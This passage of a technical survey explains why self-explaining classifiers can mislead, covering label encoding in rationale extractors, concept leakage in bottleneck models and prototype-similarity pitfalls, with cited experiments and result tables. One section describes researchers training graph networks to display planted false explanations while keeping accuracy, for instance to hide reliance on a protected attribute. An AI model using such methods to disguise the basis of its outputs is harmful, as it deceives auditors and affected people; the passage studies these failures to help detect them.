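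This design is attractive because the classifier cannot use what it never receives. If a network for diagnosing pneumonia passes only a patch of the lung to the classifier and leaves out the printed word "portable", the classifier cannot have responded to that word. Attention does not guarantee this, because a model with attention still processes every word.

The assurance holds for $g$, but the prediction comes from $f$, which includes an extractor that receives the whole input, including the word "portable". The extractor could pass on a patch of the left lung when the word is present and a patch of the right lung when it is absent. If the classifier learned to tell left from right, the model would diagnose pneumonia from the printed word while displaying only lung tissue. This failure, called label encoding, resembles the problem in models built on weights, where an input given no credit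 can still affect the prediction through the coefficients.

### How the choice can carry the answer

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated label encoding with L2X, a method that trains an extractor and a classifier jointly. On images of handwritten digits, they let the extractor pass only one pixel per image to the classifier, which identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness is very little evidence of which digit an image contains, so the extractor must have recognised the digit itself and encoded it in the pixel's position.

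They also proved that joint training favours this solution when the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many input features as classes. Under those conditions, the best solution to the objective selects at most one feature per input, because the extractor can reserve a feature for each class and a longer rationale only increases the penalty. The digit images easily meet the second condition, with 784 pixels for ten classes. The extractor can also transmit uncertainty, since there are 306,936 possible pairs of pixels and each pair could stand for a different set of class probabilities.

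Jethani and colleagues describe a related failure that would be much harder to notice than a rationale made of one stray pixel. Suppose a model predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain, and the data include troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. When troponin is abnormal, heart images best predict the risk. When it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The extractor can use the troponin value to choose which image to pass on, and the classifier can use the type of image to determine how to interpret it. Every rationale then contains real evidence but omits troponin, which influences every prediction. Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training favors omitting such a feature whenever its only role is to determine which other features matter.

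### Defining and detecting a code

These cases have something in common that Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned into a definition. An encoding rationale predicts the answer better than its visible contents should allow, and they identify the surplus through conditional dependence. If $S$ is the set of selected positions and $x_S$ their contents, the choice carries extra information when

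$$P\big(y \mid x_S,\ e(x) = S\big) \neq P\big(y \mid x_S\big).$$

The right-hand side is what the contents say about the answer. The left-hand side adds the knowledge that the extractor chose those positions.

Suppose, for example, that 100 film reviews contain the word "good", and that 70 of them praise the film while 30 say it is "not good". Given only the word "good", the probability that a review is positive is 70%. If the extractor passes on "good" from the 70 favourable reviews and "not" from the other 30, a classifier that receives "good" can be certain that the review is positive. The additional 30 percentage points come from the extractor's check for "not", which the rationale "good" does not reveal. Both rationales look sensible, so a reader could accept them without noticing that the extractor is using them as a code.

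Jethani and colleagues tried to detect encoding with EVAL-X, a separate network that they train on random selections. Each input feature has an even chance of being kept, whatever the input contains, so the selection carries no information and the network learns to predict only from the contents of the kept features. In the example, it should give "good" a probability of about 70%, and the gap between that and the classifier's certainty would reveal the encoding.

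EVAL-X works less well when the selected words are themselves informative. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes rationales built from words statistically associated with the predicted answer, using no other information about the model. EVAL-X scored these rationales above its cutoff for encoding at every length tested, from 10 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They passed because EVAL-X checks only whether the selected words predict the answer, which these do, even though they reveal nothing about how the model reached its prediction.

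### Training the two parts separately

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) instead proposes training the extractor first, then training a new classifier on the rationales alone. Because the extractor is not trained to improve this classifier's accuracy, the two cannot develop a code together, and the lemma about joint training no longer applies.

However, a code can arise even if the extractor and classifier don't cooperate. Suppose the extractor picks the word that most affects the prediction of another network trained on full reviews. That word might be "not" in the 30 unfavourable reviews and "good" in the other 70. The rationales would then be the same as in the example above, and a classifier trained on them from scratch would learn that "good" always comes from a favourable review. Jethani and colleagues raise the same problem for ROAR, an evaluation method that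 retrains a model on masked inputs. They note that if the rationales encode predictions, the retrained model can learn the encoding.

Separate training therefore helps by removing one pressure towards encoding, but it does not restore the guarantee, because the extractor still uses the whole input to choose the rationale. It ensures only that the classifier relied on the rationale alone, which joint training also ensures.

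### Networks that select part of a graph

The most thorough evidence on label encoding comes from models that classify graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, as atoms are joined by bonds in a molecule. A graph neural network starts with a vector for each node and updates it in several rounds, each time mixing in the vectors of neighbouring nodes. It then combines the vectors to classify the whole graph. In a self-explainable graph network, the extractor gives every node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1, and those with high scores form the rationale.

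Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three such networks in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*. SMGNN penalises the total of the scores, DIR keeps a fixed share of the graph, and GSAT pulls the scores towards a baseline value. Their implementation multiplies each node's vector by its score, so a node is fully hidden from the classifier only if its score is 0. On three of four datasets they set GSAT's baseline to 0.7, and they counted a node as part of the explanation only if it scored above 0.9. A node that stays at the baseline is then missing from the explanation but reaches the classifier at 70% strength, so even the assurance about $g$ does not fully hold in such a model.

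*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) had already cast doubt on these networks. The study fed each model its own rationale, then random subgraphs of the same size, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. A score of 0 means no change, so a faithful rationale should score lower than a random subgraph. One of the models, GISST, selects edges under a sparsity penalty. On artificial graphs whose class depends on a small pattern, it averaged 0.13 with its own rationales and 0.32 with random subgraphs. On molecules classified by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier, it averaged 0.22 with its own rationales and 0.15 with random subgraphs. The score for its own rationales varied by 0.15 between runs, so the random subgraphs were not reliably better. Still, a rationale that is not clearly better than a random subgraph is poor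 evidence of what the prediction was based on. The study found no model that was consistently faithful across datasets.

The training objective is part of the problem. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, showed that a perfectly accurate network of this kind minimises its loss by selecting the smallest subgraph that would receive the same prediction on its own, which they call a trivial explanation. If the task is to say whether blue nodes outnumber red ones, and a graph has five blue nodes and three red ones, a single blue node is a trivial explanation, since one blue node outnumbers zero red ones. It doesn't show the role of the red nodes or that the model is counting. Four blue nodes would be more informative, because they guarantee a blue majority however many of the three red nodes are present.

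When the task is to find a pattern, such as a ring of atoms, the smallest subgraph does provide that stronger guarantee, because adding more of the molecule cannot make the ring disappear. In other tasks, different models can have the same trivial explanations. For example, one classifier might check whether a graph has any edges, and another whether every node has an edge. If a graph passes both checks, any single edge is a trivial explanation of either prediction.

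### A code that achieves the lowest possible loss

The 2025 analysis assumes that the classifier answers correctly for any graph it receives, including a lone node. In practice, the classifier receives only rationales, so training does not require it to be correct on other graphs. Without the assumption, the rationale does not even have to contain a blue node.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues proved this for five self-explainable graph networks, including GSAT and SMGNN. Their Theorem 1 assumes that each graph fully determines its class and that every graph contains the same set of marker nodes, one for each class, so the presence of the markers gives no information about the class. An extractor can still select the marker of the correct class, and a classifier can translate that marker back into the class, so that the model reaches the lowest expected loss its training objective allows. The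 proof also assumes that the extractor makes clear-cut choices and always selects something.

To illustrate the theorem, they built a dataset in which every graph has some red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. The task is again to determine whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier outputs "yes" for violet and "no" for green.

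For a graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, the extractor finds more blue nodes than red and selects the violet node, and the classifier correctly answers "yes". The model shows the user the violet node as its explanation. If someone deletes two blue nodes, the count becomes 3 to 3, the extractor selects the green node instead, and the answer changes to "no", although the violet node is still in the graph and has not changed. An equally accurate model could select the green node for "yes" and the violet node for "no", so the same node could be the explanation for opposite answers.

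The sparsity penalty favours this code. SMGNN's loss includes the share of nodes selected, multiplied by 0.4 for the coloured graphs. The graph has ten nodes, so each selected node adds 0.04 to the loss. Selecting all eight red and blue nodes, so that the classifier could count them, would add 0.32. Selecting only the violet node adds 0.04, and the prediction is just as accurate.

The theorem shows that such a solution exists and that no other has a lower loss, but not that training will find it. The requirement that markers appear in every graph is less restrictive than it sounds, because Azzolin and colleagues extend the result to small subgraphs that vary from graph to graph, as long as each graph contains one that the extractor can reserve for that graph's class. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true evidence, the loss is no higher when the extractor selects them than when it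 selects the evidence.

### Planting false explanations on purpose

Azzolin and colleagues next asked whether someone could train a model to give false explanations without making it less accurate. They chose a meaningless rationale for each class and added a loss term that pushed the scores of the rationale's nodes towards 1 and all other scores towards 0. They switched off the usual penalties on the explanation because those penalties might have interfered.

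They did this on the coloured graphs and on three other datasets. The first represents images of digits as graphs of small image regions, and the planted rationales were regions of the background. The second contains molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, with hydrogen atoms as the rationale for one class and carbon atoms for the other. The third contains short texts labelled by sentiment, and the rationales were a comma and a full stop that each appear once in every text, unconnected to any word.

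The table gives test accuracy after ordinary training and after the attack, followed in brackets by the F1 score for the match between the model's rationales and the planted ones. All values are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | 100.0 → 99.1 (99.7) | 99.8 → 99.8 (99.4) | 100.0 → 100.0 (99.6) |
| Digits | 94.7 → 93.8 (93.6) | 41.8 → 94.7 (96.3) | 89.9 → 95.3 (94.9) |
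| Molecules | 80.6 → 79.6 (95.0) | 76.1 → 77.5 (92.6) | 79.2 → 78.2 (94.9) |
| Short texts | 84.0 → 82.6 (97.2) | 84.3 → 82.3 (95.8) | 83.1 → 82.8 (59.2) |

The match was at least 92% in every case except SMGNN on the short texts, where it was about 59%. Azzolin and colleagues attribute this to differences between the test and training texts, since the match was 96.5% on texts like those used in training. Accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points.

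On the digits, the attack improved DIR's accuracy from 41.8% to 94.7%. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that encoding the answer in the rationale can help a model learn. That may be so, but other differences in training could also have contributed. The attacked models could train for up to 1,500 passes through the data, compared with 200 in ordinary training on digits, and they trained without the usual penalties.

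The explanations are clearly false for the coloured graphs and the short texts, because every graph contains both markers. The evidence from the molecules is weaker. Carbon and hydrogen are about equally frequent in both classes, but the arrangement of the carbon atoms could still be informative.

An attacker needs control over training. A company that sells predictions from its own model would have that control and could hide the model's use of a protected attribute, such as race. A further experiment by Azzolin and colleagues shows how convincing the misleading explanation could be. They gave two corner regions of each digit image a colour that revealed the digit, then trained GSAT and SMGNN to present the digit and its immediate surroundings as the rationale, which researchers normally count as the correct explanation for this dataset. On validation data, both models' rationales matched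 that explanation with an F1 score of about 99%, and their predictions were almost always right.

Swapping the corner colours for those of another digit reduced accuracy to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the models were following the colours to the wrong answer, even though their rationales had shown only the digit. Blacking out the digit also reduced accuracy, to about 9%, which Azzolin and colleagues take as a sign that the models depend on its shape as well. The blackout may instead have removed the nodes the extractor was using to send its signal. In either case, an evaluator who compared the rationales with the accepted explanation would have given both models nearly perfect scores. Several standard faithfulness metrics also failed to reject many of the planted explanations.

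### Encoding without an attacker

The attack shows that label encoding is possible. To test whether it also happens by accident, Azzolin and colleagues trained the same three networks with their original objectives and no planted target, choosing settings that encouraged short explanations. To find false explanations, they kept the rationale, removed random parts of the rest of the graph and checked whether the prediction changed. A change meant that something outside the rationale had affected the prediction.

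On the coloured graphs, SMGNN reached 98.9% accuracy while highlighting green and violet nodes, and the test rejected 86.8% of its explanations. DIR behaved similarly, with 98.0% accuracy, although Theorem 1 does not cover its selection rule. On the digits, SMGNN highlighted the background and still classified 86.8% of images correctly, and the test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. On the short texts, DIR reached 82.5% accuracy with rationales that included punctuation and words such as "the".

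Other combinations worked well. GSAT picked out the digit in the digit images, and the test rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. SMGNN highlighted emotional words in the short texts, and the test rejected 4.3% of its explanations. The test rejected none of GSAT's explanations on the short texts, but only because GSAT returned the whole text every time.

This experiment involved no attacker, but not all of its settings were normal. DIR usually keeps half of each coloured graph, and here it was limited to 1%, which is only a node or two. Requiring such short rationales encourages the model to use them as a code for its prediction. Extreme settings don't entirely explain the result, though, because the test also rejected 59.3% of GSAT's explanations on the coloured graphs, where GSAT kept its ordinary settings. The same architecture can give faithful rationales on one dataset and meaningless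 ones on another, and a developer can't tell from accuracy which to expect.

### Whether the proposed remedies exclude a code

Some work on text trains an additional classifier on whatever the extractor leaves out. If this classifier can still find the answer, the rationale is incomplete. In the graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, the leftovers would include all eight, so a competent classifier could count them and expose the code. However, it is difficult to keep the classifier competent. CAL, a graph network, trains it to give every class the same probability, which the classifier can do by ignoring its input. The leftovers can then contain all the evidence without affecting the loss, which is why Theorem 1 covers CAL. DIR uses a method similar to the one for text, but it still highlighted green and violet nodes.

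Puli and colleagues developed a check that estimates both what the contents of a rationale predict and how much the choice of positions reveals about the label. According to Azzolin and colleagues, the check does not transfer well to graphs, because it relies on a network trained on random parts of the input. For example, if a graph has five blue nodes and three red ones, randomly deleting three blue nodes would leave two blue and three red. The correct answer would change from "yes" to "no", but the training label would still be "yes".

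Another approach relies on self-consistency. If a rationale contains the evidence that mattered, a model given only that rationale should select it again. Wenxin Tai and colleagues found in earlier work that existing graph networks often fail this check, and they investigated training networks to pass it. In a follow-up, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the failures to how graph networks score edges. An edge's score depends partly on its neighbours, and those neighbours have different weights in the rationale. They propose that edges the network treats as important or unimportant in their own right keep their scores, while the scores of other edges change with their neighbours.

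This led them to a correction that needs no retraining. They run the model a second time on its own rationale and reduce the score of each edge in proportion to how much it changed:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\,m_1\big),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the scores from the two runs and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.3 drops to 0.4, while an edge that scores 0.7 both times stays at 0.7 and overtakes it. The correction adds about 4–6% to the computing cost, and Tai and colleagues report that it consistently improved explanations. In their analysis the important edges are those in known ground-truth explanations, so it deals with noise around a rationale that is broadly right.

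Self-consistency does not exclude label encoding. In a coloured graph where red is ahead, the extractor selects the green node. If the model then receives only that node, the extractor selects it again, because blue is still not ahead. The explanation is perfectly consistent but false. The violet node fails the check under the original rule, because the extractor should select green when a graph has no blue nodes. But the violet node would pass if the extractor had one more rule, to return a marker unchanged whenever it is the only input. Training for self-consistency would reward that rule. The correction would not help either, because it leaves stable scores unchanged.

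Azzolin and colleagues (2025) propose a dual-channel network that combines an ordinary self-explainable graph network with a simple rule that uses only the features of the nodes and ignores the edges. The model learns whether to use one channel or both. In the coloured graphs, the rule could add 1 for each blue node, subtract 1 for each red one, and answer "yes" if the total is above zero. Five blue nodes and three red ones give a total of 2, so the answer is "yes", and anyone can check the sum. On three artificial and five real datasets, these networks recovered short rules and did as well as or better than widely used alternatives.

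When the rule alone makes the prediction, there is no extractor that could encode the answer in its selection. This is an advantage for tasks that depend on counting, which are hard to explain with a subgraph. But the model may also use the other channel, where an extractor still receives the whole graph and chooses what to pass on. The design does not prevent that choice from encoding the answer, and a model that needs to recognise how the nodes are connected has to use this channel.

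## Explanations in terms of concepts and prototypes

A concept model first estimates named properties of the input, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts from those estimates. A prototype network instead measures how closely parts of an image resemble stored examples. Ji and colleagues treat these as separate families, but both designs use the contents of the explanation to compute the output. If a concept model reports that a high value for "black wings" raised the score for "raven", the model used that value in its calculation. The reader still has to trust the label, because the variable called "black wings" is only a number that training has associated with that name.

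### Predicting from named concepts

The standard design comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They took ordinary image networks and resized one layer so that it had one neuron for each concept. The model then computes

$$f(x) = g(h(x)),$$

where the concept network $h$ turns the image into concept scores and the classifier $g$ sees only those scores. One of their tasks was to grade the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

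Training needs images that people have labelled with both the concepts $c$ and the final answer $y$, and it uses two losses. The concept loss $L_C$ measures how far the scores are from the true concepts, and the task loss $L_Y$ measures how far the prediction is from the true answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them. In independent training, $h$ learns the concepts from images while $g$ learns the answer from the true concepts, and developers connect the two only afterwards. In sequential training, $h$ comes first and $g$ then learns from the scores that $h$ produces. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

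$$L_Y\big(g(h(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(h(x),\,c\big),$$

where λ is the weight on getting the concepts right.

The table gives their errors. The knee error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3, and the bird errors are the percentages of species and attribute predictions that were wrong.

| Training | Knee severity | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
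| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but with joint training it lowered accuracy on the bird task by 2.4 percentage points. It also gave some protection against irrelevant cues. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing, the ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images and the joint model in 48.2%.

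### Correcting a concept

A concept bottleneck also lets a person intervene. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct the bone-spur score, and $g$ recalculates the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using recorded concept values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model benefited most, as expected, because its classifier was trained on true concept values.

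Such edits also support explanations of the form "if the model had not classified the joint space as too narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis". Koh and colleagues stress that this is a statement about a value inside the model. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the model's value for swelling could still improve its prediction, although inducing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis.

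Contrary to the pattern, replacing the scores with the true concepts slightly increased the error in a joint knee model with λ as low as 0.01. The classifier must therefore have been using information in the scores other than the concepts themselves.

### How a score carries more than its name

For example, a hypothetical model has to tell crows from ravens using a single concept, "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the true concept doesn't distinguish them. But if $h$ gives every crow a score of 0.61 and every raven a score of 0.64, and $g$ answers "raven" whenever the score is above 0.625, the model gets every species right. It also gets every concept right if a score above 0.5 counts as "yes".

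A user who asks why the model predicted "raven" would see a score of 0.64 for "black wings". The score did decide the prediction, and lowering it to 0.61 would change the prediction to "crow". But something other than wing color, perhaps beak size, made the score 0.64 rather than 0.61. The explanation is therefore correct about how the score affected the prediction but wrong about what the score measures. This failure, called concept leakage, resembles label encoding, except that the signal is in the size of a number rather than the choice of a rationale.

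Leakage also means that correcting a concept score can make the model's prediction wrong. If a birdwatcher confirms that a crow has black wings and raises the score for "black wings" from 0.61 to 1, the model will classify the crow as a raven.

A heavier concept loss wouldn't remove the code. For a concept that is present, the usual loss on a score $s$ is $-\ln s$, which is 0.49 for the crows and 0.45 for the ravens. If $h$ raised the scores to 0.96 and 0.99, the losses would fall to 0.04 and 0.01, but the gap between the species would still be 0.03, and $g$ could still separate them with a higher threshold.

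### Experiments on leakage

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that leakage can arise even when nothing in training rewards it. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Their model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every image. They trained it sequentially, so the concept network was not trained to tell odd from even. A classifier that received only the two concept scores should have predicted odd or even correctly half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

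A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary the network has learned for that concept. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the "is a 4" score also reflects a digit's general shape. The score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images vary most, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. Sequential training prevents the concept network from being optimized for the classifier's task, but the classifier can still use any information the scores contain.

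Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues left out a concept that the task needed. The data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two of them were true. Two concepts settle the answer when they agree, but when they disagree, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the third. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The best possible AUC from the true values of two concepts is 0.875, which an ordinary network given those values reached. A joint bottleneck model with scores for the same two concepts reached 0.999. Its scores also encoded the third concept, which either score alone could predict with an AUC of about 0.75.

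When the model was given a spare, unlabelled neuron for the missing concept, the neuron did not reliably represent that concept, and the two named scores stayed impure. Forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, returned to the knee X-rays and trained models with one concept at a time. Predicting severity from the true value of one concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models with a single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, and with all ten concepts their error was 0.42. A joint model could therefore predict severity nearly as well from one number, labelled as a single clinical finding, as from all ten. Independent models had errors between 0.58 and 0.79,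 close to those from the true values, so their concepts matched their labels much better. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that only independent training may achieve the purpose of concept bottlenecks.

They also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence a score, to see what the bird concepts responded to. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. They caution that saliency maps may be unsuitable for this purpose. Still, there is reason to expect such a result, because Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same attributes. A network could therefore learn to recognise the species from its head and infer the leg colour from that. The leg-colour score would be accurate, but the network would have identified the species first instead of using leg colour to identify it.

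### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect the code in the crow and raven model, so researchers have looked for measures that can. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a score reveals about the answer with what the true concept reveals. For concept $i$, their concepts-task leakage score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

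$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the concepts, and $I$ is how much knowing a variable reduces that uncertainty. With equal numbers of crows and ravens, the true concept "black wings" removes none of the uncertainty and the score removes all of it, so the measure is at its maximum of 1. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, applies the same idea to the information in one concept's score about another's.

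Parisini and colleagues tested these measures on pairs of models that looked equally good. Two models for images of three-dimensional shapes had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the task, and differed only in λ (0.1 and 0.01). When all the scores were replaced with true concept values, the model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a classifier trained on true concepts, while the model with λ = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short. Both leakage measures were clearly higher for the model with λ = 0.01. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

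The measures also helped them trace the causes of leakage. It was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the final classifier was too simple for the task. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts record, so training rewards the model for encoding that information in a concept such as tumour grade. A doctor who then corrected the grade would change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

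Good results after a correction do not rule out leakage, although bad results are good evidence of it. A concept embedding model, for example, computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction only selects which of the two the classifier receives. Either vector can carry any other information about the image. On the bird data, Parisini and colleagues found that the vector matching the true concept value gave the classifier more information about the species than the other vector did. A correction might therefore improve the answer because it selects the more informative vector, regardless of what the concept means. Parisini and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the accuracy of these models on the bird data hardly changes when developers remove up to 90% of the concepts.

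A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs, with one training run each. Concepts-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic variant. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores didn't explain the prediction.

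Other measures follow the same principle. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures how much better the learnt concepts predict the answer than the true ones do, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. In one example, a model that predicts whether a person is male uses the concept "young" to encode the name of a basketball team. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) also proposed an information-based measure and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. They validated it mainly on synthetic data, where the amount of leakage is known. All these measures need the true concept values, which many newer models lack because their concepts come from another model.

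### Removing leakage or making use of it

The most direct remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the classifier receives it. The crow and the raven would then both have a score of 1, so the score could no longer distinguish them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts are unrelated to the answer. The model was highly accurate with unrounded scores, but rounding reduced its accuracy to near 0.5, as it should have. A network could still pass extra information through rounded concepts by predicting some of them incorrectly, for instance by giving ravens a 0 for black wings, but that would show up as concept error. Mahinpei and colleagues also warn about the number of concepts, because even a modest set of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, drawn at random, together captured more about the digit images than one might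 expect.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training objective creates no bottleneck, because it requires each variable to contain information about its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. They add a penalty to discourage the extra information. For a yes-or-no concept, the variable's target is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. Crows and ravens would share the target of 3 for a concept present in both. The model also adds random noise to the variable, which would blur a small difference such as that between 0.61 and 0.64.

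To test the penalty, they withheld some of the properties that determine the answer and measured how much information about them the concept layer still contained, beyond what the true concepts contain. The table shows this extra information as a percentage of the original uncertainty, first for an ordinary bottleneck and then for the strictest version of their model, followed by the change in task accuracy.

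| Dataset | Unnamed information | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 28.1 → 0.0 | 99.9% → 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (object shapes) | 18.1 → 0.0 | 100.0% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5 → 17.6 | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 → 2.4 | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 → 0.7 | 91.1% → 88.7% |

On MPI3D, an ordinary network with no concept training scored 35.0, so the ordinary bottleneck, at 28.1, had filtered out rather little. Almudévar and colleagues rightly argue that the large drop in accuracy on this dataset should not count against the method. The concepts contain very little information about an object's shape, so nearly all of the original 99.9% accuracy came from information outside the named concepts. The results on photographs are less impressive, since on CIFAR-10 most of the unnamed information remained even under the strictest penalty.

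Few developers would accept an accuracy of 25% to eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, therefore rejects that goal. He argues that real concept sets are almost always incomplete, so an accurate model needs information from elsewhere, and developers should aim to control where that information goes. He calls leakage benign if the concept layer preserves information that the named concepts miss and if correcting a named concept replaces all of the layer's information about it. To encourage this, he adds a loss term that measures the task error when every concept is set to its true value.

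His main example is a bird classifier that uses 22 named attributes and 500 unlabelled neurons. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the 22 attributes, and it predicted the attributes almost equally well. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the restricted model. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0.

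This is good evidence that the named attributes keep their proper roles in such a model, but weaker evidence that they explain its predictions, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come from something other than the 22 attributes, and the explanation doesn't identify it. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concept set is incomplete. That seems wrong for a model with rounded concepts. Its prediction depends only on the listed values, so the list accounts for the prediction completely, even when the prediction is poor. An incomplete set rules out having both a complete explanation and high accuracy. Anyone who builds a large model this way, such as Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck, faces the same choice.

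Models that learn their own concepts have no human labels to check the scores against. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's network illustrates each concept only with the images that score highest on it, so these images cannot show that scores of 0.61 and 0.64 stand for different species. Learnt concepts also may not match the ones that experts use. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the ten knee concepts from such a network, the error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for their bottleneck models.

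### Networks that compare images with prototypes

Prototype networks also use training images to convey meaning, but they compare the input with prototypes as part of making the prediction. Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, in 2019, and Rudin recommends this kind of network for images. ProtoPNet converts an image into a grid of vectors, one for each patch. It also stores a set of prototypes for each class, and during training it replaces each prototype with the vector of the closest patch from a training image of that class. The model can therefore show the image patch that each prototype came from.

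For a new image, the network finds the patch vector $z$ that is closest to a prototype $p$ and computes the similarity

$$s_p = \max_z\ \log\frac{\|z-p\|^2 + 1}{\|z-p\|^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.05 gives 3.0. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the similarities. If a sparrow's head matches one prototype with a similarity of 3.0 and its wing matches another with 0.7, and both weights are 1, those two prototypes add 3.7 to the score. The user sees the two patches next to the training patches they matched.

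The sum is exact and correctly reported, but "similar" here means that two vectors are close in a space the network has learned. Nothing in the training requires patches that are close in that space to look alike. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed how much closeness in that space can differ from visual similarity. One experiment added specially constructed noise to images, and another used the faint artefacts left by JPEG compression. Both distorted ProtoPNet's comparisons and produced incoherent decisions. In terms of the formula, a change a person would overlook can reduce a patch's squared distance from 1 to 0.05 and raise its similarity from 0.7 to 3.0.

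The noise experiment proves that the gap exists, but someone has to design the noise, so it is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. The compression experiment is more worrying in practice. Photographs from different sources often differ in compression, and if most pictures of one species came from a single website, a network could match them by their compression artefacts. It would still display two sparrow heads, and a viewer would naturally assume that the plumage had made them similar. As with "black wings", the network would have correctly reported the similarity's effect on the prediction, but the viewer would be wrong about what the similarity measured.

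The location of the match can be misleading too. A patch vector is computed through many layers that each mix in information from neighbouring patches, so it can depend on a much larger area than the box the user sees. The recurrent networks in the attention debate had the same problem. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, developed measures of how much a match depends on the image outside the highlighted region. They also proposed a correction and found that it worked on leading prototype networks.

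A correctly placed box shows only where the network found the resemblance. A head patch has a colour, an outline, a texture and a degree of image compression, and any of these could have brought its vector close to the prototype. Finding out which one did would require changing them one at a time and checking whether the similarity falls.

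## Tests that remove parts of the input

If an explanation identifies the true basis of a prediction, deleting the parts of the input it identifies should change the prediction, and deleting everything else should leave it much the same. Removal tests check both. They work best on explanations that consist of weights or selected inputs, since these point to parts of the input that an evaluator can delete.

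### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

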